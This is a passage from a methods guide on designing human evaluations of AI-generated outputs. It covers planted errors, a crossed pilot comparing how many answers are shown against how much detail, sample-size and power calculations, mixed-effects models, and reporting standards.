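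Those hours are worth saving only if evaluators still find the errors. If they catch 80% of known errors with one output on the screen, they must catch more than 55% with three to find more errors per hour (0.80 × 53.7/77.8 = 0.55). Errors found per hour is a suitable measure for a designer who wants to learn about a system's typical mistakes, but not for someone who must approve every output and can't accept more missed errors in exchange for speed.

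Asking evaluators about each pair of outputs separately can cost much more than asking about the whole set at once. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers judged how varied sets of five responses were. Asking one question about each set cost $360 in total, while asking about each of the ten pairs in each set cost $1,120, even though each question about a pair cost less.

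### Known errors

The designer can plant known errors to find out what evaluators miss. Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong prompt, and crowdworkers rated them below the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. This shows that most of the crowdworkers were paying attention, but not that they could spot an error such as a wrong date. The same crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found in confidently worded answers.

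An evaluation should include some obvious planted errors to check attention and some realistic ones to measure skill. If evaluators catch 80% of the realistic planted errors and flag 40 other apparent errors, the outputs probably contain about 50 genuine errors. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the genuine ones and the 40 include no false alarms. It is also imprecise when there are few planted errors. With 20, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

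Planted errors can affect the scores of nearby text, as the corrupted sentences in the 2022 WMT campaign did. The designer should put planted errors in separate documents where possible and exclude those documents from the systems' scores.

### A pilot that crosses number with detail

The effects of showing more outputs and more detail may depend on each other. Quoted evidence might help someone judge one answer, but be too much to read when three answers each have their own quotations. Separate experiments on the number of answers and the level of detail would miss this, so the pilot should vary both together, using four displays that show either one answer or three, with or without quoted evidence.

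Suppose the pilot uses 120 factual questions. Each question has a target answer, and half of the target answers are wrong. Experts who never saw the evidence display set the gold labels for these answers. When evaluators see three answers (k = 3), the other two come from other systems and appear beside the target. Evaluators judge every answer on the screen, but the analysis compares only their judgements of the target answers, which are the same in all four displays.

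The designer divides the questions into four blocks and the evaluators into four groups, then rotates the displays so that each group uses a different display for each block. Each evaluator judges every question once and uses all four displays, and every question is shown in all four displays. The order of the blocks should vary within each group, so that practice doesn't always favour the same display.

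For a first estimate of the sample size, suppose accuracy without evidence is 70% and the designer wants to detect a rise to 76%, about the gain that unpractised fact-checkers got from evidence. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power), the number of judgements needed on each side of the comparison is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

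where p₁ is 0.70 and p₂ is 0.76. This gives about 855 judgements with evidence and 855 without, or 1,710 in total. The crossed design can use the same judgements to compare one answer with three. But to find out whether evidence helps six points more with one answer than with three, the pilot would need about four times as many judgements, or 6,840. A pilot with only 480 judgements could reliably detect an average effect of about 11 points.

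These numbers assume that all judgements are independent, which they aren't when the same people judge the same questions. A model for the crossed pilot is

log-odds of a correct judgement = μ + aK + bD + cKD + uᵢ + vⱼ

K is 1 when evaluators see three answers and 0 when they see one, and D is 1 when they see evidence and 0 when they don't. The term uᵢ accounts for evaluator i's skill and vⱼ for the difficulty of question j, while c measures how much the effect of evidence differs when evaluators see three answers instead of one. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend this type of model, a generalised linear mixed model, for automated benchmarks, partly because it separates the sources of variation. If evidence helps much more for some evaluators or questions than for others, the model should also let its effect vary across them.

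The designer can then estimate the sample size by simulation:

1. Run a small trial to estimate how much evaluators and questions vary.
2. Choose the smallest effect that would change the decision.
3. Generate many artificial datasets with that effect and a given number of evaluators and questions.
4. Analyse each dataset as planned, and count how often the analysis detects the effect.
5. Increase the numbers until this happens often enough.

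*A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used simulations to plan a study of pairwise judgements, and defined power as the chance of recovering the right ranking. The target was 0.90. Estimated power was 0.87 with 60 participants and 0.92 with 80, so the researchers set 80 as their minimum. They eventually recruited 106 people, who made 3,180 judgements. Recruiting more than 80 was a sensible precaution, because the 95% confidence interval for the estimate at 80 was 0.89 to 0.95, which extends below the target.

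The effect chosen in step 2 should not be copied from the small trial. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) calculated from its own results that comparing accuracy across six conditions would require 154 observations for one dataset and 22,395 for another. The paper attributes the larger number to noisier results, but the number can also be large because the conditions happened to produce similar accuracy, and a difference too small to matter doesn't justify collecting that many observations.

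A pilot that finds no significant loss of accuracy with three answers doesn't prove there is none. The designer should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, perhaps three points, and adopt the faster display only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss.

### Fixing and reporting the protocol

After the pilot, the designer should fix the protocol before collecting the main data. If the pilot led to changes, the designer should exclude its judgements from the main results. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions to answer in advance, including how many outputs each system contributes, what evaluators see and how the researchers will check quality. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) provides an updated datasheet for recording such details. Checklists for finished papers can also help at this stage, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models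 in healthcare* (2026) points out, because they can reveal gaps that can still be filled.

The plan should state the main comparison, the stopping rule and how ties will be treated. OpenAI encouraged contractors to mark ties but dropped them when training the reward model. In an evaluation, dropping ties would exaggerate the difference between two similar systems. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks evaluators to report the smallest effect they could detect, how they handled multiple comparisons and what they assumed about dependence between observations.

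*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 recent papers with human evaluations of longer texts against 20 reporting criteria, and the median paper met seven. Only 22% described how they ensured the quality of annotations. None used a power analysis to choose its sample size, although *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* had recommended this in 2020. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median was three annotators and 170 samples, which is too few to detect small differences between systems reliably. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), a study of summaries, 100 samples gave about a 20% chance of detecting a small difference, and 500 gave about 50%.

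The final report should show the screen that evaluators saw and state k, the level of detail, how many people judged each output, and how outputs were assigned to screens. It should give margins of error and report results separately for right and wrong AI information. *Evaluating NLG systems* (2023) advises archiving every individual rating so that others can check the analysis. Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own study as a template for concise reporting, and it shows why such checks are useful. The paragraph gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for yes-or-no questions, but the paper's methods section gives 81% and 0.51.
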